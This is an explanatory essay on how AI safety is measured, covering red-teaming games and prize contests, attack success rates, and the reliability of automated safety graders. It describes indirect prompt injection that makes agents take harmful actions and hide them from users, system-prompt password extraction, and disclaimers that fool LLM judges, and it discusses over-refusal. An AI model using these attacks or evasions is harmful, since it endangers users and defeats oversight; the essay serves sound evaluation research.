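Even a perfect rating would measure only a narrow part of harmlessness. A model could easily swear on request but refuse to give instructions for a fraud, and a sensible developer might want that, because a swear word on the player's own screen hurts nobody while the instructions could hurt someone. A model could also learn to avoid a list of rude words without learning to recognise a dangerous request. In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), offensive language was among the five most common types of attack, but attacks that sought non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively more often. A game about set phrases would almost completely miss these attacks, which the paper suggests may be subtler.

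The 60-second limit affects the result too. Wei-Lin Chiang, who also ran Chatbot Arena, told Latent Space that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, could take 30 to 60 seconds or more to reply. Unless the clock stops while a model is working, a player would get only one or two attempts against a model like that, and it would look robust just because it is slow. The limit also rules out long conversations in which an attacker gradually overcomes a model's refusals.

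*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, found motives such as fun and attention on social media. One person had a viral tweet about getting ChatGPT to rewrite the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Many of the hobbyists also wanted to expose risks so that developers wouldn't build them into future systems. Players with these motives will test a model energetically and for free, but they will do it where the results are entertaining.

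Incentives also affect which attacks people try. Some of the paid crowdworkers in Anthropic's project used a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, because it let them finish tasks faster. Anthropic considered this low-quality data. Players who want a high place on the leaderboard have a similar reason to reuse one trick, so thousands of rounds might test a model against only a few ideas.

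One of the Latent Space hosts asked whether the top 1 percent of red-teamers might not be taking part. Angelopoulos suggested giving people better tools and rating the users as well as the models. Later in the interview he said the team was really building the site for skilled red-teamers and wanted to make them "excited and happy". Player ratings can correct for differences in skill among participants, but they can't show what the absent experts would have done. A high rating for a model means it resisted the people who took part, using these phrases, in one-minute attempts.

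### Whether an easily persuaded model is worse

LMSYS didn't present the game as a safety test. The launch post says that easily persuaded models "are not worse: they are just more controllable", and that this can be good or bad depending on the use.

This view is reasonable because the player asked for the rude phrase and nobody else will read it. A novelist may need a character who swears, and a model that won't write the line is refusing a harmless request. Pasch's Chatbot Arena data showed how often models already do that. If most of the phrases are merely crude, a model that resists them for a minute may just be prudish.

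The weak point is the word "controllable". A model in everyday use takes instructions from several parties, including the company that trained it, the business that built a product on it and the person typing. Suppose a school buys a tutoring program whose maker has told the model not to swear. If any pupil can talk the model out of that instruction, the pupil has more control over it and the maker has less. So an easily persuaded model is more controllable only for the player. The game also doesn't show whether a model says rude words because its developer sees no harm in them or because its attempts to refuse fail.

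This means neither end of the model ranking is best for everyone. Someone choosing a model for adult fiction might start from the bottom, while the school would start from the top. Arena couldn't add the rating to a headline score without first deciding whether resistance earns or loses points, and the launch post leaves that question open.

### What became of it

A week after the launch, LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) listed red teaming among the areas the platform would expand into. In the Latent Space interview, Chiang called RedTeam Arena "very early stage" and suggested a game in which players try to extract a password hidden in a model's instructions. That game would have been much closer to a real harm and just as easy to score. Angelopoulos said that the group was an academic lab with too few people and needed active help with red teaming.

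The expansion doesn't seem to have happened. When LMArena's team announced in April 2025 that it was forming a company, it promised more evaluations like its arenas for web development, code repositories and search, but did not mention red teaming. Arena later released a public dataset with the full history of its leaderboards, which covers ten arenas, including four for generating or editing images and video, but not RedTeam Arena. The game is also missing from the leaderboards listed on Arena's site in 2026 and from the Arena changelog for April to October of that year.

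LMSYS also promised to publish the game's data "after a short responsible disclosure delay". In October 2026, two years later, Arena's copy of the post still included this promise and an invitation to play. No dataset appears to have come out, and it is unclear whether the site is running. Without the data, outsiders can't check the additive formula, the effect of forfeits or whether the model ratings match any other measure of safety.

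Arena has published no reason for keeping the game's model ranking off its main leaderboard. Two plausible explanations are the shortage of staff and the lack of a shared scale, since a model in the game is paired with a phrase and plays against a person, never against another model. The founders were also wary of building their own judgments into the default ranking. When a Latent Space host asked why the version that corrects for answer style wasn't the default, Angelopoulos replied that doing so means "you're introducing your opinion". Penalizing models for being easy to jailbreak would have introduced a much stronger opinion, which Arena had already declined to endorse in the launch post.

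## Prize competitions and attack success rates

Prize competitions pay people to attack models, and a win is closer to real harm than in RedTeam Arena, where people played for fun and won by getting a model to say something rude. In a prize competition, a win might mean getting an AI system to hand over another patient's medical records. The best-known contests run on Gray Swan Arena, a website owned by the AI security company Gray Swan, which reports more than 23,000 participants on its page *Test Safety at Scale*.

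### How a contest produces a ranking

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sponsored Gray Swan's 2025 contest together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. The contest ran from 8 March to 6 April and targeted agents, which are models that can use tools to take actions such as sending an email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

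The organisers first wrote 44 target behaviours. Each specifies an agent's job, rules and simulated tools, and a violation for participants to cause. One agent is a medical clerk that must never open the records of anyone but the current user. Another sells insulin and must stay under a legal price limit.

Participants then picked a behaviour and a model to attack. All 22 models had code names, and anyone who tried to identify them could be disqualified under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. The rules also banned automated tools, so people had to write every attack by hand.

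An automated judge assessed each attack immediately. Depending on the behaviour, the judge was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, a majority vote of three language models, or both. Participants could appeal against a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to staff at UK AISI. They had no reason to appeal when an attack was wrongly accepted, so those errors went uncorrected and the counts of successful attacks are probably a little high.

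Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) ranked the models by dividing successful attacks by chats. These are seven of the 22:

| Model | Chats | Successful attacks | Success rate per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
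| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

Seven of the 22 models in this ranking appear only under code names, at their developers' request, so their results don't help someone choosing a model. The ranking also leaves out over-refusal. The contest set aside $10,000 of its $171,800 in prizes for examples of over-refusal, but those examples didn't affect the models' rates.

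### Two meanings of attack success rate

The percentages in the table are rates per attempt, meaning the share of all attempts that worked. "Attack success rate" can also mean a rate per behaviour, the share of target behaviours on which at least one attack worked. In the 2025 contest, this second rate was 100 percent for every model.

Both figures are correct, but only the first can be used to rank the models. The rate per behaviour also depends heavily on how many times people try. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) faced about 2,500 chats for each behaviour. If each chat had only a one in a thousand chance of success, there would be about a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

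People often confuse the share of attack attempts that succeed with whether any attempt succeeds. The summary of a talk by Andy Zou, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), reports "100% attack success rates" and then one violation every 25 chats, a rate of 4 percent. A chart caption in The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes rates of 1.5 to 6.7 percent as how often a model "fails at least once", but those are rates per attempt, and every model in the chart had failed at least once on everything it was tested on.

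### The 2026 contest

Gray Swan's next big agent contest tested agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The user may never find out. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email, 15 with coding agents and eight with agents that operate a computer screen. The results leave out four scenarios from a pilot round.

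Each chat in this contest was one attempt at an attack. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was therefore 3.2 percent per chat but 12.8 percent per submission, a fourfold difference. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the rate per chat, which is safer because participants can raise the rate per submission by submitting only attacks they expect to succeed, without finding any more weaknesses.

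The same issue may explain a discrepancy in the 2025 results. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7 percent across types of attack, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.5 percent. The average may include only submitted attacks. By the same measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 percent of the time and direct ones 5.7 percent.

Attack success rates per chat in 2026 ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at 1.0 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 percent and Kimi K2 at 4.8 percent. This time the rate per behaviour also differed between some of the models. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

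In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and met the conditions on its reply in about 53 percent of those, which gives its attack success rate of 8.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 met the reply conditions in about 24 percent of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its 0.5 percent success rate implies that it took the action in about 2 percent of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about eight times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 if only actions count, and 17 times as vulnerable if the reply conditions count too. A ranking could reasonably use either definition of harm, but it has to choose one.

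### What happens with more tries

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so a third kind of rate measures the chance of at least one success within a set number of tries. Zou and colleagues measured it with the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a fixed test built from the contest's attacks. They rechecked the successful attacks with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each pairing of model and behaviour, giving 4,700 attacks to run against 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models committed violations on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours. With ten, most models were close to 100 percent.

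Attack success rates vary more with the number of attempts for stronger models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100.

If every try had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

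P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 4.7 percent, this gives 38 percent for ten tries, close to the real figure, but 99 percent for 100 tries, which is far too high, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose attacks work 10 percent of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The overall rate is then 5 percent for one try, 33 percent for ten and 50 percent for 100, and more tries would not raise it further.

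The setting can affect attack success more than the number of attempts does. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li tested whether extra tries also change the models' ranking. AI models attacked other models for up to 15 rounds per match. The attacker could see what had failed in earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each round. Each defender played 315 matches, and the table shows the share it had lost by each round.

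| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A ranking based on one round would have shown almost nothing. GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 up to round ten and slightly less safe at round 15, but the gaps are small enough to be chance. Attackers also did better when they could see their earlier attempts. In a separate test with the same 15-try limit, those that could see them won 13 of 36 matches, and those that couldn't won none.

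For a public ranking, the best single figure is probably the attack success rate within a fixed number of tries per scenario, with every scenario weighted equally. A one-try rate is a fair measure for mass emails, but it understates the risk from a persistent attacker. With unlimited tries, the success rate for each behaviour tends towards 100 percent for every model. A limit of around 10 or 15 tries separates most current models, and a leaderboard can publish the one-try rate next to that figure. It should also label the attacks as prewritten or adaptive, since these are different tests.

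Developers seem to be moving this way. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates from July 2026 after one try and after 15. The rate rose from 0.2 to 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, from 0.5 to 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 3.1 to 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among models from outside Anthropic, Muse Spark had the lowest rate after 15 tries, at 16.5 percent.

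Those results come from a newer benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. TechFeed reports that it replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score on the old one. The 33.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 therefore don't measure progress between the two models. Old attacks become outdated, which is the main argument for holding contests. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that tests have to keep changing because real attackers do. Gray Swan plans to repeat its contest every quarter, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026).

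### How participants' choices affect the rates

In a live contest, prizes influence which models participants choose to attack and how long they persist. In 2025, each participant could score only once for each behaviour on each model, so anyone who had broken a behaviour had no reason to attack it again on that model. The remaining effort probably went to the combinations of model and behaviour that were hardest to break. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking received 118,905 chats, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

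When participants stop attacking a behaviour after their first success, the success rate per attempt falls for models that are weak on some behaviours and strong on others. Suppose attacks on a model work 10 percent of the time on one behaviour and 1 percent of the time on another. With equal effort on both, the overall rate is 5.5 percent. If participants stop at their first success, they need about 10 tries for the first behaviour and 100 for the second, and two successes in 110 tries is 1.8 percent. A second model that fails 5.5 percent of the time on both behaviours would score 5.5 percent under either approach. The first model would therefore appear three times as safe in the contest, although the two are equally vulnerable on average.

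Replaying attacks also distorts success rates. The 2025 rules told participants to keep successful attacks private, but they could use the same attack on every model, and each new model it broke counted as a new success. Suppose someone fails 40 times on model A, succeeds on the 41st try, and then breaks model B with the same text on the first try. Model A's rate is 2.4 percent and model B's is 100 percent, although the same attack broke both. Starting with model B might have reversed the result. Models that join late are at a disadvantage because participants already have attacks that work on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the rate for o3, which entered near the end.

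Dziemian and colleagues reduced some of these problems in 2026. Each participant saw the models under different random names, listed alphabetically with the first selected by default, so people started with different models. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher attack success rates. But the top 50 participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so the rates mostly reflect those 50 people's attacks. One person's near-identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

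Five participants tied at the top of the 2025 players' table with 924 successes out of a possible 968 (22 models times 44 behaviours), and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The identical scores suggest that they had no combinations left to break. A success rate per attempt doesn't account for this kind of skill, whereas RedTeam Arena's formula was an attempt to rate the players alongside the models.

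Rerunning the same attacks on every model means participants no longer choose which attacks each model faces, but their earlier choices still affect which attacks are in the set. Of the 2,679 successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, 344 had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, but attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A set made up mostly of attacks on weaker models is therefore an easy test for the strongest ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the contest, but in the rerun Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier had higher rates.

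The organisers' choice of behaviours can matter just as much. Jain and colleagues played 60 matches per model in each of two scenarios. In the first, a coding assistant had to protect a password from another user's session, and attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 38 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 times. In the second, a reviewer had to ignore a forged update to a paper's scores, and attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 zero times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47 times. Either scenario alone would give a confident ranking of the two models, but the two scenarios would rank them in opposite orders.

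### Crashes that count as wins

In March and April 2026, Jain and colleagues also ran an open competition that shows how much effect a bookkeeping rule can have. Teams submitted harnesses, the code around a model that writes its prompts, manages its memory and reads its output. Some harnesses attacked and others defended, all running on the same model, gpt-oss-20b. The final rounds had 18,422 matches.

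The defender's software crashed, timed out or returned an error in 838 of those matches, and the competition counted each as a win for the attacker. These made up about a fifth of all recorded wins. The researchers recalculated the results under other rules. The last column below is derived from their figures for team T10, whose software failed in about half its matches.

| How a crash counts | Gap between best and worst defender | Attack success rate against T10 |
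|---|---|---|
| As a win for the attacker | 44.7 points | 53% |
| As a failed attack | 29.4 points | 3% |
| Not at all | 26.5 points | 6% |

T10 was the worst of the 21 defenders under the first rule and the best under the other two. None of these rules is quite right. A defender that crashes hasn't leaked anything, but it also hasn't completed its task. Excluding crashes is fair only if they are unrelated to the attack, because a defender that tends to crash on the most dangerous inputs would be scored mostly on easier matches. The best solution is to rerun the crashed matches and publish the crash rate separately.

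### The model or the software around it

In Jain and colleagues' competition, attackers beat the best defender 6 percent of the time and the worst 32 percent, excluding crashes, although both defenders used the same model. A contest between harnesses can therefore produce widely different scores without comparing any models.

In *ACEA* (September 2026), Shen, Toyoda and Leung tried to separate the two effects. They built a platform where an attacking program and a defending program compete over a separate target chatbot that holds made-up secrets. One defence filtered messages in three stages and the other made a single yes-or-no check. They ran each defence on a large model and on one about 40 times smaller, with 30 rounds against each target. The table gives the attack success rate per round for three of the four targets.

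| Defence | Model running the defence | GPT-4o as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | Ministral 3B as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage filter | large | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Three-stage filter | small | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single check | large | 4% | 0% | 63% |
| Single check | small | 13% | 0% | 70% |

The three-stage filter performed almost the same with the small model as with the large one, but replacing the filter with the single check let many more attacks through. Shen and colleagues conclude that their platform's results reflect the defending framework rather than the model running it. This applies only to the model inside the defence, and the choice of target model mattered most. With the same weak defence, attackers never succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but succeeded in 70 percent of rounds against Ministral 3B.

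The platform also recorded whether the defence or the target model stopped each attack. In one 30-round run, a minimal defence had a perfect record even though it blocked nothing, because the target refused every request by itself. A ranking of safety products that didn't check for this would favour products assigned to the most cautious models.

The study is small, and most of the figures come from single runs. When the researchers ran one pairing three times, the attacker succeeded in 20, 0 and 20 percent of rounds. They also did not record which model was each target and later inferred it from request logs. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the other two models in the table.

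Gray Swan's 2026 contest avoided the problem by testing models without their usual safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues asked for safety filters to be switched off where developers normally apply them, and they turned off extended reasoning for most models. This made the models easier to compare, but the results are a poorer guide to how products behave. In the graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, a larger difference than many of the gaps between models.

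## Safety classifiers and LLM judges as graders

Gray Swan's 2025 contest produced about 1.8 million attack attempts. One person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need more than ten years to read them all. A safety ranking that covers thousands of answers therefore replaces the human vote with an automated grader, so an attack success rate of 4 percent per attempt means that the grader flagged 4 percent of the answers.

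The cheapest grader checks answers against a list of phrases. Safety classifiers and LLM judges cost more but can handle more kinds of answers. All three make mistakes, which lower some models' scores more than others'.

### Matching refusal phrases

In keyword matching, a program receives only the model's answer and searches it for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". It then labels the answer as refused or complied. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a phrase from the list. Keyword matching takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer the same label.

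Keyword matching counts a harmless answer as a jailbreak if it contains no apology, as can happen when a model misunderstands the request, changes the subject or produces gibberish. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) measured the error on 100 answers labelled by three experts. The published error rates imply that 38 of the answers were harmful. Keyword matching flagged 33 of those, but also 33 of the 62 harmless ones, so it would have reported an attack success rate of 66 percent. GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, also flagged 33 of the harmful answers but only three harmless ones, for a rate of 36 percent.

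Keyword matching sometimes does better than its reputation. HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests, and its makers had people label a collection of models' answers. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that keyword matching had an F1 score of 0.74 on those answers, while a much more elaborate method built on language models scored between 0.54 and 0.79, depending on the model that ran it. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful answers a grader catches with the share of its flags that are correct.)

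Keyword matching can also serve as a first pass. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counted a reply of a few words containing "can't help" as a refusal, and sent long replies with refusal language to an LLM judge. One such reply declined to write a tweet mocking people's appearance and offered a kinder one, and the judge correctly labelled it a refusal. The paper counted substantial replies with no refusal phrase as compliance without any further check. This method would probably mislabel vague, cooperative-sounding refusals, the kind people like best, as compliance.

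### Classifiers trained to recognise harm

A safety classifier learns from labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier started as Llama 2 13B, a general model. It takes a description of a harmful behaviour and an answer, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the answer is an example of that behaviour. Some researchers have instead reused online content moderation classifiers, which look only for harmful or toxic text. Mu points out that detecting such text is a different task, since an answer can be toxic without fulfilling the request, and a harmful answer can use neutral language.

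*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. The classifier caught 97.4 percent of the harmful answers, and 83.5 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that it flagged about 16 percent of the harmless answers. A model that gave only harmless answers would therefore get an attack success rate of about 16 percent if its answers were as hard to grade as these. Plain refusals are easier to grade, so a well-behaved model should get a lower rate in practice.

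Classifiers can do much worse on hard cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four safety graders with human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the graders did barely better than chance. People labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals, so this result doesn't measure the graders' general error rate. It does suggest that a ranking can't rely on one grader to filter out another's false alarms.

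Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. When the harmful requests were undisguised, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45 percent of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent of those from Gemma 27B.

False alarms add up when an attacker gets many tries. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless answers, independently each time. For a model that never gives a harmful answer, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37 percent after 15 tries and 95 percent after 100. Schwinn and colleagues saw this with an attack that sends up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. So a ranking that reports success within a fixed number of tries should have every success rechecked before it counts.

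### LLM judges with written criteria

An LLM judge receives the answer, a set of written criteria and usually the request. It can return a yes or no, a score or a category, often with a reason. Changing what the judge measures takes only new instructions, but small choices in those instructions can change the result.

AgentHarm, a test of whether models will carry out harmful tasks with tools, has a judge that looks only for refusals. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces the judge's criteria. Short apologies and replies that point the user towards something legal count as refusals, but giving up because a tool failed does not. In that study, GPT-4o mini judged each of the model's messages separately, and a single refusal made the whole run count as refused. A model that carried out nine harmful steps and refused the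 tenth would get the same label as one that refused at the start.

Graders seem to be more accurate when their criteria are more structured. Mu compared six graders, five of which used the same underlying model, with human labels. On one set of 400 answers, the most accurate was JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and checks how well the answer covers each. It matched the human label 92.3 percent of the time. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, matched 89.5 percent of the time, and HarmBench's older classifier 88.3 percent.

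JADES's creators built that set, but JADES also came first on a second set that a rival's creators built. The second set contains 330 answers, none of which are refusals. Only 73 are harmful, so a grader that called everything harmless would be right 78 percent of the time. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, was right 85.5 percent of the time, and more than a third of the answers it flagged as harmful were harmless.

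Scale AI, a data company, publishes a safety ranking in which each prompt has its own list of yes-or-no questions. Several models answer the questions, and the harm score is the share to which a majority answers yes.

Which model a judge uses can matter more than how the judge is structured. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) gave eight graders the same instructions and the same answers to jailbreak attempts, 900 from Qwen2.5 7B and 900 from Gemma 3 12B. Each grader had to label every answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish.

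| Grader | Qwen answers labelled compliance | Gemma answers labelled compliance | Qwen answers not labelled refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% |
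| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% |

The attack success rate for the same Qwen answers is 1 percent with one grader and 25 percent with another. The three graders at the top of the table labelled most of the harmful answers as evasions, especially when the harmful content was inside a story or a historical account. Gao found a similar weakness in three other small models, which detected between 6 and 65 percent of harmful answers. Without the three weakest graders, the highest attack success rate in Bin Safi's study is still about twice the lowest on the Qwen answers and 2.7 times the lowest on the Gemma answers.

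High agreement with a reference grader can hide a failure to detect compliance. Llama 3.1 8B matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference grader, on 78 percent of the Gemma answers without labelling any as compliance, because most of the answers were refusals and it labelled those correctly. People who labelled small samples put compliance at about 27 percent for Qwen and 28 percent for Gemma, higher than the estimate from any grader in the table.

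The definition of a refusal also affected the results. Some answers explained how to protect card data when the request was for ways to steal it. Counting these as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of Qwen answers that Claude Opus 5 labelled as non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. The compliance rate barely changed, which is a good reason to publish both rates.

### How AI judges treat refusals

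All the graders so far had instructions to look for harm or refusal, but an LLM judge can also replace the Arena voter and simply pick the better of two answers. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B vote on the 49,938 battles from his earlier study of refusals.

| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Lost | Tied | Technical refusals won | Normal answers won |
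|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 8% | 51% | 41% | 16% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 24% | 50% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with people. Part of the gap arises because the AI judges declared far fewer ties and so gave more wins to every type of answer. Counting a tie as half a win narrows the gap but doesn't close it, with ethical refusals scoring 28.5 percent with voters, 40.5 percent with GPT-4o and 34.5 percent with Llama. For technical refusals, GPT-4o's score is close to the voters' and Llama's is lower, so the AI judges don't simply favor refusals in general.

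Pasch also adjusted for answer length, similarity to the prompt and the type of opposing answer. An ethical refusal then lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Voters penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges penalized technical refusals more. Pasch suggests that safety training led the judges to rate ethical refusals more highly, though his data can't establish the cause. He takes no position on whether the voters or the judges are right.

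Replacing voters with an AI judge to add harmlessness to a ranking would give cautious models more credit without anyone having decided how much caution should count. Some of that extra credit would go to over-refusal, since Arena's moderation tool found nothing unsafe in most of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds.

### Rewording, disguise and family ties

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how much verdicts depend on the wording of the criteria. Their judges read a written safety policy and records of agents at work, then labelled each record safe or unsafe. The researchers then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning hadn't changed.

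Even when the researchers ran an identical prompt three times at the setting that should minimise randomness, pairs of verdicts differed between 0.7 and 6.8 percent of the time, depending on the judge. Rewording the prompt caused further changes for most judges. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed a further 9.1 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and rearranging the sentences changed a further 10.4 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's. Rewording caused no extra changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, though 6.3 percent of its repeated verdicts differed.

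Switching the judges from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. The judges were correctly following their instructions, but two leaderboards could test the same model with the same judge and publish very different rates of unsafe responses because one policy used "must not" and the other "should avoid".

Graders can also be manipulated. Gao found that harmless text placed around a harmful answer reversed most of the small LLM judges' correct verdicts but few of the HarmBench classifier's. A search that used the classifier's weights misled it too. Manipulation of this kind could affect a ranking even if no developer cheats, because a model that habitually adds disclaimers could score better than one that gives the same harmful content without them.

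A judge might also favour models from its own company, perhaps because it was trained to prefer the same style. There is little evidence on this in safety grading. Three of Bin Safi's graders assessed a model from their own company, and the results show no sign of favouritism. The compliance rate Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Google's Gemma was about 76 percent of the average rate given by Claude Opus 5 and the two gpt-oss models. For Qwen, which is made by Alibaba, the figure was 73 percent. Bin Safi warns that the data can't separate the effect of coming from the same company from that of the two models' different refusal rates.

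Even a small bias could matter near the top of a ranking, where the gaps between models are small. A simple precaution is to exclude each judge from grading its own company's models, or at least to publish each judge's scores separately.

### Agents in nine languages

Grading gets harder when the judge has to read a long record of actions, or a language it handles badly. A network of government AI safety institutes tested both difficulties together in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They gave two agents 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Two LLM judges marked each run as a pass or a fail, and human annotators marked the same runs.

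The large closed model, used as a judge, disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language. A smaller open model, whose developer says it supports only English, disagreed on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The judges were usually too lenient. They classified one request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other tasks, the agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People called that a failure because some of the harm was under way, but some judges passed it. One judge noted that an agent had started the task but still labelled the run an outright refusal.

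A consistently lenient judge skews an average pass rate, whereas errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The two agents' average pass rates were about 46 and 23 percent, so a judge that was wrong on 30 percent of tasks, always in the same direction for one agent, could erase the gap between them. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the human annotators, so a correction based on another language could push the Mandarin scores the wrong way. The exercise ran each combination of agent and language only once, and the annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm.

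A lenient judge can also hide the weakness that a multilingual test is meant to find. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request for tactics to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the featured person's permission. Two models refused in English but answered in full when the prompt was in Telugu. One gave a step-by-step procedure that ended with a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section.

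### HarmBench under two graders

A benchmark score depends on the questions, but just as much on how they are put to the model and how the answers are graded. HarmBench has 400 requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to them and grades the answers with the Llama 2 13B classifier. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, sends the requests unmodified and uses a different grader, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page.

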